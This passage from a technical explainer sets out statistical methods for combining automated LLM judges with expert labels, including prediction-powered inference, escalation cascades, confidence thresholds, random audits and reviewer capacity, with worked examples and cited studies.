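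estimate = experts' average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on the rest − judge's average on the sample).

The weight λ sets how much the judge's scores count. At full weight (λ = 1), the estimate is 75% + (80% − 82%) = 73%. This is the same as the average-gap correction described earlier, which subtracts 7 points from 80%.

The adjustment makes sense because the judge passed slightly more of the sample than of the rest. The sample probably happened to contain slightly better outputs than usual, so the experts' 75% is probably a little high.

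Full weight makes this adjustment too large. Experts pass 72 of the 82 outputs that the judge passes (88%) and 3 of the 18 that it fails (17%). An output that the judge passes is therefore 71 percentage points more likely to be good than one that it fails, and full weight would be right only if that gap were 100 points. A 2-point difference in the judge's pass rate suggests a difference of only about 1.4 points in quality.

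The weight that gives the smallest margin is

λ = Cov(*Y*, *F*) / ((1 + *n*/*N*) Var(*F*)),

where *Y* is the expert's verdict, *F* is the judge's, *n* is the number of labelled outputs and *N* is the number that only the judge has scored. From the table, the covariance is 0.72 − 0.75 × 0.82 = 0.105 and the variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.148, so λ is about 0.68. The estimate becomes 75% − 0.68 × 2, or about 73.6%.

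A more intuitive calculation gives the same answer. The judge passed 1,602 of the 2,000 outputs and failed 398. If 88% of the passes and 17% of the failures are good, about 1,473 outputs are good, or 73.6%.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 80% | 1.8, ignoring bias |
| Experts alone | 75% | 8.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 71.4% | About 11 |
| Prediction-powered, full weight | 73% | 7.2 |
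| Prediction-powered, best weight | 73.6% | 6.7 |

With full weight, the variance of the estimate is

Var(*F*)/*N* + Var(*F* − *Y*)/*n*.

The first term is tiny because *N* is large. The second depends on how much the gap between judge and expert varies from one output to the next. If a judge scored every output exactly 7 points too high, the correction would remove the error completely. A judge that is right on average but often too high or too low on individual outputs helps much less.

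The evaluator would need about 161 labels to get a margin of 6.7 points from expert labels alone. Using the 1,900 automated scores therefore saves about 61 expert labels.

### Why a poor judge does not bias the estimate

If experts label a random sample of outputs, the judge's average score on that sample should differ from its average on the rest only by chance, however lenient or erratic the judge is. The difference is zero on average, and multiplying it by any fixed weight doesn't change that. The experts' average is unbiased, so adjusting it by this weighted difference gives an estimate that is also unbiased.

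If a judge passes every output, its pass rate is 100% on both groups, so the adjustment is zero and the estimate stays at 75%. A judge that decides by coin toss would make the estimate less precise, because its pass rates on the two groups will differ by chance. At full weight, it would increase the margin of error from 8.5 points to about 13. The best weight for such a judge is zero, which leaves the experts' own result unchanged. The evaluator has to estimate the best weight, but this adds little error with a reasonable number of expert labels.

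"Unbiased" here means the method would, on average, give the same answer as having experts label every output. The estimate therefore doesn't account for faults that experts also miss.

Kim uses a more general method called doubly robust estimation, which also works when some outputs have a higher chance of expert review than others. The evaluator predicts the expert's label for every output, usually from the judge's score, and averages the predictions. For each output that an expert did review, the evaluator then adds the prediction's error, divided by that output's chance of review. An output with a 1 in 20 chance stands in for 20 like it. Written out for *T* outputs,

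estimate = (1/*T*) Σ [*m* + (δ/π)(*Y* − *m*)],

where *m* is the predicted label, π is the chance of review, and δ is 1 if an expert reviewed the output and 0 otherwise.

The method has this name because its estimate is valid if either the predictions or the chances of review are right. An evaluator who draws the sample knows those chances exactly, so poor predictions only make the estimate less precise.

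### Judge-only intervals on real translations

Skipping the correction can do severe harm. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) tested this on six sets of machine translations from the field's annual competitions. People had already scored every translation in these sets, so the true difference between any two systems was known. In each trial, the researchers drew a random sample of translations, kept the human scores for 20 to 200 of them, and used only automated scores for another 800. They ran 1,000 trials for each set-up.

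One of the automated judges, GEMBA, uses a language model. Its 95% intervals for the difference between two systems contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. A bias of about two and a half standard errors is enough to cause a failure rate like this. When Gao and colleagues combined the same judge with human scores through prediction-powered inference, the intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human scores alone.

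The study also proposes a measure for choosing a judge for this purpose, the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio. For each pair of translation systems, the evaluator calculates the difference between their human scores on each source text, then does the same with their automated scores. The squared correlation between these two sets of differences is roughly the share of human annotation that the judge saves, and the ratio is the average of these squared correlations over all pairs. A judge with a ratio of 0.4 lets the evaluator reach the same precision with about 40% fewer human-scored texts.

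A judge can have a high ratio without agreeing with human scores. Adding ten points to every one of its scores doesn't change the ratio, and even a judge that tends to prefer the worse translation can have a high ratio, because a negative weight reverses its scores. The ratio ranked automated metrics quite differently from the usual measures of how well they rank whole systems. A metric that ranks systems well by itself may therefore add little when combined with human scores.

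Gao and colleagues also found that the combined estimate is more precise when people score both systems on the same source texts. Using separate texts for each system increased the estimate's variance by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset. Some texts are harder than others, and scoring both systems on the same texts keeps those differences from affecting the comparison.

### How many reviews an evaluator needs

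Kim turns the variance formula into a way of planning a study. The evaluator first works out how many reviews would be enough without a judge. In the worked example, 200 reviews would give a margin of 6 points. If *R*² is the share of the variation in expert scores that the judge's scores explain, the number of reviews needed with the judge is

*n* = *n**(1 − *R*²) / (1 − *R*² × *n**/*T*),

where *n** is the number needed without it and *T* is the total number of outputs the judge scores.

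In Kim's example, *n** = 200 and *R*² = 0.70. If the judge scores 2,000 outputs, 65 expert reviews give the same precision as 200 expert reviews alone. Scoring more outputs barely helps, because the number of reviews needed can never fall below 200 × (1 − 0.70) = 60. The table applies the formula to other judges and other numbers of scores, with the same target precision.

| Variation explained by the judge | 400 outputs scored | 2,000 outputs scored | Unlimited |
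|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 190 | 182 | 180 |
| 40% | 150 | 125 | 120 |
| 70% | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 90% | 37 | 22 | 20 |

The judge in the worked example agrees with the experts on 87% of outputs, but its scores explain about 40% of the variance in the expert labels. With those scores, an evaluator who wanted a margin of error of 6 points would need about 125 expert reviews instead of 200.

Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, shows how soon extra automated scores stop reducing the error much. The study estimated how many of the top four results from a product search were relevant. Thirty human-labelled queries alone gave a standard error of 4.45. Adding 60,000 queries scored by Claude 3 Sonnet, at a cost of $946, reduced it to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled queries would have given. Adding only 3,000 scored queries did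 nearly as well and would have cost about $47 at the same price per query.

The main difficulty with Kim's formula is that *R*² has to come from a pilot study, and a small pilot estimates it imprecisely. If 30 pilot outputs give an *R*² of 0.70, the true value could easily be anywhere from about 0.47 to 0.85. If the evaluator plans for 0.70 and collects 65 reviews, but the true value is 0.50, the result will have the precision of about 126 reviews instead of the intended 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value, or checking how the formula's result changes across a plausible range of values.

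### Reviewing more where the judge is weaker

Automated judges do better on some kinds of output than on others, so an evaluator can use stratified sampling, dividing the outputs into groups (strata) and choosing what share of each group experts review.

Kim's example has two groups of 500 outputs. The judge explains 80% of the variation in the first group and 30% in the second, and the target is again the precision that 200 reviews would give without the judge. The design that needs the fewest reviews takes 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, or 94 in total. A design that concentrates reviews where the judge already does well, with 150 from the first group and 45 from the second, needs 195 to reach the same precision.

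If reviews cost the same and scores vary equally in both groups, the best review rate in each group is proportional to √(1 − *R*²). Because of the square root, the rates differ less than the values of 1 − *R*² do, and the group where the judge does well still gets some reviews.

Stratifying saves few reviews compared with using a single review rate. In this example, a single rate would need about 101 reviews, so stratifying saves only seven. The largest saving Kim reports is 12.9%, when the judge explains 80% of the variation in one group and 10% in the other. When those figures are 60% and 30%, the saving is barely 2%. Stratifying is worthwhile if the groups are obvious in advance, but probably doesn't justify a separate study to find them.

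### A limit on what the judge can save

Kim's 70% may not be achievable when testing new systems that could be better than the judge, which is where expert labels are most needed. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the system under test, no method of removing the judge's bias can cut the number of expert labels by more than half, however many outputs the judge scores. This result applies to right-or-wrong scores, and a slightly weaker version covers judges that give a continuous score.

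The reason is easiest to see with two-answer questions. Suppose the system and the judge each get 90% of them right, and the evaluator uses the judge's answers as the answer key. In the best case, the judge correctly answers every question the system gets wrong, so it catches all of the system's mistakes. But the judge's own mistakes then fall on questions the system got right, and it marks those answers wrong. Half of the answers it rejects are therefore correct. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is 0.44, so 100 expert labels combined with the judge's verdicts are worth at most 100/(1 − 0.44), or about 180, expert labels alone.

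For a very accurate system and an equally accurate judge, the factor approaches two but does not exceed it. In Kim's terms, *R*² cannot exceed 0.50, so matching the precision of 200 expert reviews always takes at least 100 expert reviews, even with the judge's scores.

If the judge is more accurate than the system, larger savings in expert labels are possible, though not guaranteed. In the worked example, the judge is right on 87% of outputs and the system on about 74%, yet even with unlimited automated scores, the expert labels would be only as informative as 1.66 times as many labels used alone. Dorner and colleagues tested real models on exam questions and chatbot comparisons, and rarely saw savings of more than a factor of two. The exceptions were leading models judging much weaker ones. A judge can also be more accurate than the system it checks if it has something the system lacked,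 such as a reference answer, so the limit is no reason to give up on judges for new systems.

Without expert labels, a judge that is worse than the systems it tests can rank them in reverse order. Suppose a judge gets 80% of two-answer questions right. One system gets all of those right and half of the rest, so its true score is 90%. Another gets every question right. Scored against the judge's answers, the first system still gets 90%, because it shares half of the judge's mistakes, but the perfect system gets only 80%. Dorner and colleagues calculate that the judge would have to agree with the truth on more than 99% of each system's outputs to be sure of correctly ranking systems that differ by a couple of points.

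### Comparing the methods

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, worked out which methods are most precise for pass/fail verdicts when there are plenty of labels. Three are equally precise: prediction-powered inference with the best weight, the method that uses the 88% and 17% in the worked example, and maximum likelihood, which finds the quality and error rates that make all the observed verdicts most probable. Prediction-powered inference with full weight is less precise, and Rogan–Gladen is the least precise.

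The differences are large when the judge is weak. In simulations where the judge was right only 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the best ones.

When the judge gives scores instead of pass/fail verdicts, a single weight may not be enough. Experts might see a much bigger difference between outputs the judge scores 4 and 5 than between those it scores 1 and 2. In simulations of this situation, Chen and colleagues got narrower intervals by estimating the average true quality separately for each judge score, or by fitting a curve. All the corrected methods remained unbiased, so the choice among them affects only precision.

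They also tried the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. They took three pairs of models with 414 to 494 votes each, kept 10% of the votes as labels, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the same answers. The table shows how the 90% intervals for one model's win rate performed over 1,000 random splits.

| Method | Width of the interval (points) | Contained the true win rate |
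|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | Narrow | From 0% to nearly 100% of the time |
| Best three methods | 27–30 | Close to 90% |
| Prediction-powered, full weight | 35–44 | Slightly above 90% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76–96 | 100% |

A Rogan–Gladen interval 90 points wide is almost useless for estimating a win rate. The best three methods were not impressive either. About 45 votes alone would give a 90% interval about 24 points wide, so the judges seem to have added nothing. They predicted people's choices poorly, with Youden's *J* between 0.14 and 0.46. In this test, the correction helped by keeping a bad judge from making the estimate worse.

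*The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly small benefit for a system that looks up documents before answering. The study estimated how often the system behaved properly, meaning it answered correctly when it had found the right documents and declined to answer when it had not. With 200 human-labelled cases, the 95% interval was 9.4 points wide. Adding 5,000 cases scored by GPT-4o-mini narrowed it to 8.0 points, about as much as 75 more human labels would have. The judge accepted 43% of the system's wrong answers, so each verdict carried little information, and a stronger judge would probably have helped more.

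Some methods accept a small bias for a more precise estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses maximum likelihood but keeps the judge's error rates within a range that the expert labels make plausible. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, this reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%, roughly what 10% more labels would achieve. Grouping the outputs by the judge's confidence and treating each group separately reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. However, the estimate will be biased if the range is wrong.

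Rogan–Gladen's approach is still useful because the error rates show what is wrong with a judge. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses them to test whether a system's failure rate is below a safety limit. Suppose the limit in the worked example is 35%. The judge fails 60% of bad outputs and 4% of good ones, so it would fail 0.60 × 35% + 0.04 × 65% = 23.6% of the outputs of a system exactly at the limit. It failed 20% of this system's outputs, but the error rates come from only 100 labels. Once the test allows for this, a system passes only if the judge fails less than about 17% of its outputs, so this one does not pass.

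The experts' labels alone would have been enough to pass the system, since they failed 25 of the 100 outputs and a test at the same level of confidence allows up to 27. If the evaluator had known the judge's error rates exactly, the threshold for the judge would have been 22%, and the system would have passed that test too. *Noisy but Valid* calls the loss from estimating these rates the "Oracle Gap", and works out how good a judge must be before it improves on human labels alone. It also acknowledges that prediction-powered methods are usually better at detecting that a system is safe.

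### Labels that are not a random sample

All of these corrections assume that the labelled outputs resemble the rest. If the experts in the worked example had labelled only outputs that the judge failed, because only those were in their review queue, they would have passed about 17% of them. Prediction-powered inference with full weight would add this 17-point gap to the judge's overall pass rate, raising the estimate from 80% to 97%.

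Labels from escalated cases therefore can't be treated as a random sample, which is one reason to keep a random audit alongside any system for choosing individual cases. Less obvious selection also causes bias, for example when reviewers skip long outputs or when the labels date from before an update that changed the system's answers. Divekar warns that even a gradual change in what users ask could invalidate the correction.

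Doubly robust estimation can account for each output's chance of review if the evaluator set those chances. It can't account for outputs that had no chance of review, or for cases that reviewers chose for reasons nobody recorded.

### Error rates from another system

With the Rogan–Gladen correction, an evaluator can measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them without new expert labels, provided the rates are the same on every system. The rates may differ for a new system if its mistakes are harder for the judge to spot.

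Suppose the judge from the worked example passes 85% of a new system's outputs. With the old error rates, the estimate is (0.85 + 0.60 − 1)/0.56 = 80%, nine points better than the old system. But if the new system's bad answers are more persuasive, and the judge catches only 40% of them instead of 60%, the correct estimate is (0.85 + 0.40 − 1)/0.36 = 69%, so the new system is slightly worse than the old one.

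Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this happening with real models. On biology exam questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge and one set of error rates for both models, the Rogan–Gladen estimate was that Gemma was 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). The uncorrected scores also placed Gemma behind, but by only about 13 points, so the correction made the error much worse. The judge was far worse at marking Gemma's answers (*J* = 0.09) than Qwen's (*J* = 0.38).

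Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at about 15 points, and its confidence interval did not contain the true value. Changing the formula does not reliably correct the estimate when the judge is this weak.

Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and *J* for each system, and the difference in *J* between systems, all with intervals. A clear difference rules out shared error rates, but the lack of one does not prove that sharing them is safe. On maths questions, the interval for the difference included zero, but correcting both models with shared error rates still put Gemma clearly behind, even though the two were almost equally accurate.

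### Too few labels

A small sample of expert labels can make an estimate look far more certain than it is. Suppose a judge disagrees with experts on 5% of outputs, and the evaluator collects 20 labels. There is a 36% chance that the sample contains no disagreements. Prediction-powered inference with full weight would then make no correction, and the usual formula would give the correction zero uncertainty. The evaluator would report the judge's raw pass rate with a margin of error of one or two percentage points.

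The methods also rely on averages following a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when there are few labels or a few extreme scores. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, the standard test for a difference between two systems gave false alarms too often when labels were few. They offer a permutation test, which repeatedly and randomly swaps the order of the two systems on each text and checks how often a difference as large as the observed one appears by chance. This test gave fewer false alarms, but it misses more real differences and needs the differences to be roughly symmetrical around their average.

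Estimating the weight λ from the same few labels adds another source of error, which the usual margin of error doesn't include. With 20 labels, it may be better to leave out the judge's scores. If experts pass 15 of the 20 outputs, an exact 95% interval for the system's quality runs from 51% to 91%. If that is too wide to support a decision, the evaluator needs more expert labels rather than more automated scores.

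## Deciding which outputs an expert should see

Correcting an automated judge's average score doesn't change its individual verdicts, so unsound advice that the judge passed is still marked as a pass. If every output needs a reliable verdict but experts can read only some of them, the evaluator has to decide which ones to send to the experts.

### From fixed checks to an expert's verdict

Evaluators usually start with the cheapest step, a program that runs fixed checks, such as whether a dose is within the permitted range. An automated judge then scores what the program can't settle, and the evaluator estimates how likely each of the judge's verdicts is to be right. The evaluator accepts the verdicts that are likely to be right and sends the rest to an expert, who has the final say.

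In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) evaluate an AI coach for dental hygiene students. For the early steps, they sensibly use code for any check that has a known answer and give the judge only criteria that a rubric can define. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds a step before an output goes to an expert, in which an uncertain judge searches the web and tries again. This can save the expert's time when the judge was only missing a fact.

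In *Grading the Grader*, Zheng and Hsu (2026) tested a simple cascade on 153 data-analysis tasks, each with one correct number as its answer. LAMBDA, a system of AI agents that writes and runs code, attempted the tasks. A program then looked for LAMBDA's answer in the output and accepted it if it was within 2% of the correct number. When the program rejected an output, GPT-4o-mini read it in full, extracted the intended answer and allowed a 3% difference. Finally, a person read the transcripts. LAMBDA was right on 72 tasks.

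| Layer | Correct answers it added | Correct answers still missed | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 62 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Person | 2 | 0 | Not measured |

The person read all 153 transcripts so that the study could measure the other layers. In normal use, people would read only the 83 outputs that both automated layers rejected, and would find two correct answers among them. The other 70 contained no errors, so nobody would need to read them, although a sample of that size is compatible with an error rate of about 4%. The person worked alone and could see the automated grades during a first pass over short excerpts, which may have influenced the labels. Verdicts from the excerpts alone matched the final label on 89% of tasks.

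Changing how LAMBDA gave its answers helped more than adding a layer. LAMBDA often ended with suggestions for further analysis, or stopped before giving a result. Asking it up to twice for a single number let the automated layers recognise 70 correct answers, up from 25. Many outputs that seem to need an expert may only need a clearer answer from the system.

Other outputs needed an expert to explain why they differed from the reference answer. In one task, LAMBDA reported a *p*-value of 0.006 and the reference answer was 0.012. Both automated layers correctly recorded a mismatch, but it takes someone who knows statistics to see that LAMBDA had run a one-sided test where the reference used a two-sided one.

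### Signals for escalation

Most outputs have no reference answer, so the evaluator needs some other sign that a verdict may be wrong. One option is to ask the judge how confident it is, but this used to work badly. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) measured how often GPT-4-turbo stated higher confidence in a verdict that people agreed with than in one they disagreed with. On a set of chatbot answers, it did so 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

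Newer models do better with suitable instructions. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) told judge models that they tended to be overconfident and had them argue both sides before deciding. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 8.9 to 3.8 percentage points. The main alternative is to use the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, but Anthropic has never provided these for Claude, and Google stopped providing them with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

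Another option is to run the judge several times and send the output to an expert if the verdict changes. A changing verdict is a good reason to involve an expert, but a stable one can still be wrong. Repetition increases confidence in an error if the wrong answer is the most common one (*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, 2026). If a judge has a 70% chance of getting a certain output wrong on each run, the majority verdict will be wrong 84% of the time with five runs and about 97% of the time with 21.

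In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) asked models graduate-level science questions 50 times each and found that they often repeated the same wrong answer. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its runs on 77% of the question sets, and 48% of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and it was answering questions rather than judging outputs, but a judge that repeats a misconception would look just as reliable.

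Disagreement between automated judges can flag errors for expert review only if the judges make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three inexpensive language models with Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. On the errors Jev was most confident about, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated these errors. Some of the "errors" may reflect unwritten conventions among the human raters, but either way, disagreement between the judges would have flagged very few of them.

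The kind of case can help an evaluator decide which outputs to send to an expert when the judge's confidence is not a useful signal. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), Jev came within 3 points of GPT-6's accuracy when the verdict could be determined directly from the text, but was 7 to 28 points behind on expert knowledge, code, maths and logic puzzles. An evaluator can therefore send every maths answer to an expert, however confident Jev is.

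The reason for a judge's doubt also affects who should see the output, since a reviewer can't resolve an unclear rule by reading more carefully. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) built a system for moderating online content. Its judge can answer that the evidence is inconclusive or that the policy does not cover the case. They propose sending cases with poor evidence to senior reviewers and using gaps in the policy to update it.

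Finally, the decision should depend on what a mistake would cost. If the expert will get the answer right, escalation is worthwhile when

probability that the judge is wrong × cost of a mistake > cost of a review.

Bachar and colleagues based the cost of a mistake on the customers it might drive away, and estimated that a review costs about 64% as much. At those costs, a review is worth its cost only if the judge is more than 64% likely to be wrong. If a mistake costs 50 times as much as a review, as a medical one easily could, the cut-off is 2%. Using a single confidence threshold for both kinds of output would waste reviews on one or let through too many errors on the other.

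### Setting a threshold in "Trust or Escalate"

Jung and colleagues use human labels to find a confidence threshold above which an automated judge's verdicts agree with people's at a chosen rate. They need the labels because a confidence score of 0.9 does not by itself mean a 90% chance that the verdict is right.

In their study, the judge picks the better of two texts. To estimate the judge's confidence, they show it five choices made by one annotator and ask it to predict that annotator's choice on the new pair. They repeat this with examples from four more annotators and average the five probabilities for each text. If the probabilities for text A are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, the judge chooses A with a confidence of 0.74.

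Jung and colleagues call this method Simulated Annotators. For GPT-4-turbo on the chatbot answers, it reduced the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from 21.7 points to 9.5. Imitating real people seems to explain only a small part of the gain, since examples with random labels still reduced the gap to 11.3 points.

To set the threshold, the evaluator collects a few hundred pairs with human labels, starts with a high threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, the evaluator counts the *n* pairs the judge would accept and the *k* on which it disagrees with people. The upper limit on the true disagreement rate is the largest *R* for which

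P(Binomial(*n*, *R*) ≤ *k*) ≥ δ,

where δ is the accepted risk that the limit is too low. The evaluator stops before this limit exceeds the target. The table shows a made-up example with a target of at most 10% disagreement and δ = 0.1.

| Confidence threshold | Pairs accepted | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 5 | 4.2% | 7.6% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 13 | 6.5% | 9.3% |
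| 0.85 | 240 | 20 | 8.3% | 11.1% |

The evaluator chooses 0.90. At 0.85 the observed rate is also below 10%, but the true rate could easily be above 10%. When Jung and colleagues set GPT-4-turbo's threshold by the observed rate alone, its accepted verdicts on summaries met a 90% agreement target in only 47.5% of trials.

With the margin, the method guarantees, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, that the accepted verdicts will reach the target rate of agreement. The guarantee covers accepted verdicts as a group, not any single verdict or any one kind of output, such as answers to questions about children. It assumes that the labelled pairs and the new ones are random draws from the same source. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by setting thresholds on answers from some chatbots and applying them to answers from others. The method still met the target in over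 90% of trials. Moving from chat to medical advice would be a much bigger change.

The method can accept many verdicts only if higher confidence also goes with less disagreement. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that this relationship weakens when a judge has to choose the best of many answers. With one judge, lowering the confidence threshold raised the agreement rate instead of reducing it in 14% of comparisons with five candidates and 34% with twenty. Selecting a shortlist and then choosing from it mostly solved the problem.

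Jung and colleagues used three automated judges in sequence. Mistral-7B judged each pair of outputs first, and a pair moved on to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4-turbo only if the previous judge wasn't confident enough. If none of the three was, the system gave no verdict. Coverage is the share of pairs that received a verdict.

| Material | Target agreement with people | Coverage | Trials that met the target |
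|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (TL;DR) | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot answers (Chatbot Arena) | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Chatbot answers (Auto-J) | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

When GPT-4-turbo judged every Chatbot Arena pair alone, it agreed with people only about 78% of the time, so the cascade's higher rate is a real gain. But out of 10,000 pairs, the cascade would leave about 3,700 without a verdict. The study did not send such pairs to people, who would find them hard to settle. On a sample of Chatbot Arena pairs, an average of 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority when the cascade gave no verdict, compared with 90.2% when it did. One reviewer per escalated pair may therefore not be enough.

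The judges in that study are now very old, but the approach also works with current ones. Li, Miao and colleagues fixed a confidence threshold in advance, let Jev decide the pairs above it and escalated the other 31% of the 1,610 pairs to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. Rao and Callison-Burch also found that such cascades mainly save money. Even with ideal thresholds, their cascades beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, because the models that received Jev's uncertain cases tended to make the same mistakes as Jev. Escalation improves accuracy only if the second judge is right where the first is wrong, which is a good reason to send some of the uncertain cases to people.

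### Finding what the judge missed

An automated judge can agree with experts on most outputs and still miss many of the faults. Reviewing only the outputs it flags won't reveal this, because experts never see the faults it misses.

Suppose a judge flags 1,000 of 10,000 outputs, and experts find faults in 400 of the flagged outputs. Counting only these would give a fault rate of 4%. To look for misses, the experts also review a random sample of 300 of the 9,000 outputs the judge passed. They find faults in 6, or 2%, which implies about 180 faulty outputs among all 9,000.

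| | Outputs | Read by experts | Faults found | Estimated faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Passed | 9,000 | 300 | 6 | 180 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,300 | 406 | 580 |

The estimated fault rate is 5.8%, and the judge caught 400 of about 580 faults, or 69%.

These estimates are imprecise because they rest on only six faults. The exact 95% interval for the fault rate among passed outputs runs from 0.7% to 4.3%, or about 70 to 390 faults. The overall fault rate could therefore be anywhere from 4.7% to 7.9%, and the judge's catch rate from 51% to 86%. An audit four times as large that found 24 faults would narrow the range for the catch rate to 60–78%. Even if an audit of 300 found no faults, there could still be about 90 among the 9,000 passed outputs.

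The experts' mistakes matter more when faults are this rare. If they wrongly fail 1% of sound outputs, about three of the six faults found in the audit will be false alarms. A second expert should check all six and reread some of the outputs that the first expert passed. Audited outputs are best mixed into the normal queue with the judge's flags hidden, since reviewers who see a flag may anchor on it. The evaluator can audit risky kinds of output at a higher rate, as long as the calculation accounts for the higher rate.

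Without an audit, attempts to improve the judge can make it worse. In this example, 60% of the flags are false alarms, so a developer may well try to reduce them. Suppose a new version flags only 600 outputs, of which 360 are faulty. The reviewers will be pleased, because 60% of the outputs in their queue are now faulty instead of 40%. But 40 more faulty outputs get through, and the catch rate falls from 69% to 62%.

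An audit is also the main way to find errors that the judge makes with high confidence. In tests by Li, Miao and colleagues, confidence was at least 0.9 for 12% to 21% of Jev's errors on pairs and 25% to 41% of GPT-6's. Raising the threshold enough to catch these errors would also mean escalating many correct verdicts.

The audit in the example finds only six of the 180 missed faults, so correcting those six outputs leaves 174 faults in place. Experts should look for what the six outputs have in common. If four of them involve doses for children, the evaluator can send every output about children's doses to an expert, whatever the judge's confidence, and then run another random audit to check whether fewer faults are missed.

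### When reviewers have too much to read

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the limit on review as

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*,

where *V* is the number of outputs that need review, *L* is the time a proper review takes, and *C* is the time reviewers have. In the example, the 1,000 flagged outputs and 300 audited ones would take 325 hours at 15 minutes each. If the reviewers have only 200 hours, they will have to spend about nine minutes on each output or leave some unread.

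*Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, who search less and grant more patents when promotion reduces the time they have per application. The patents they grant are also less likely to be valid on average. Rushed reviewers of AI outputs might similarly pass more faulty work, which the evaluator would mistake for a fall in the fault rate.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires as more actions are escalated. The simulation used 125 actions that an AI coding agent might take, such as deleting files. The reviewer caught every dangerous action in the first 50 reviews, after which their reliability fell by 2 percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. Escalating 72% of the actions let through 22% of the dangerous ones, while escalating all of them let through 39%. The increase follows directly from the assumed rate of fatigue, so the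 simulation shows that too much escalation can be harmful but not how much real reviewers can handle.

Overload can also be hard to notice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated requests for approval can make review reflexive long before anything visibly fails. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent and felt confident even though they missed defects. Planting known errors in the queue tests reviewers' attention better than asking them about it.

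A fixed confidence threshold makes the workload unpredictable. The cascade that Li, Miao and colleagues tested escalated 25% of pairs on one benchmark and 65% on a harder one. A team that had hired enough reviewers for the easier benchmark would have more than twice as much to read on the harder one. It would be safer to set aside time for the random audit, rank the flagged outputs by the expected harm from a mistake, and review as many as the remaining time allows. With 200 hours, reviewers could read the 300 audited outputs and the 500 highest-ranked flagged ones. The evaluator then has to hold back the other 500 until someone can read them, or release them knowing that about 40% of flagged outputs are faulty, though the share is probably lower among these 500 if the ranking works.

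Experts can review fewer outputs when they have better signals of which ones are likely to be wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Since their accuracy was so similar, the difference probably came from how well each system's errors could be picked out for review.

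## Why an observed outcome is stronger evidence than a judgement

An evaluation that uses experts' time well still treats their verdict as the standard. An expert who approves advice is predicting that it will help, or at least do no harm, when somebody uses it. The outcome shows whether that prediction was right. Specialists in testing call a score's ability to forecast later performance its predictive validity. For AI evaluation, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines this as a score's ability to predict how a system performs in deployment.

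Agreement between an automated judge and an expert is weak evidence that an output will work in practice, because both read the same output and can miss the same faults.

### Errors that judges and experts share

Suppose people use 1,000 outputs from an AI system, and 200 of them fail.

| | Work in use | Fail in use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and expert both pass | 760 | 150 | 910 |
| Only the judge passes | 20 | 0 | 20 |
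| Only the expert passes | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Both reject | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The judge and the expert agree on 96% of outputs, with a kappa of 0.69. Each passes 93% of outputs, but only 80% work. All 40 disagreements are over outputs that work, so a third expert who settled them would find no failures.

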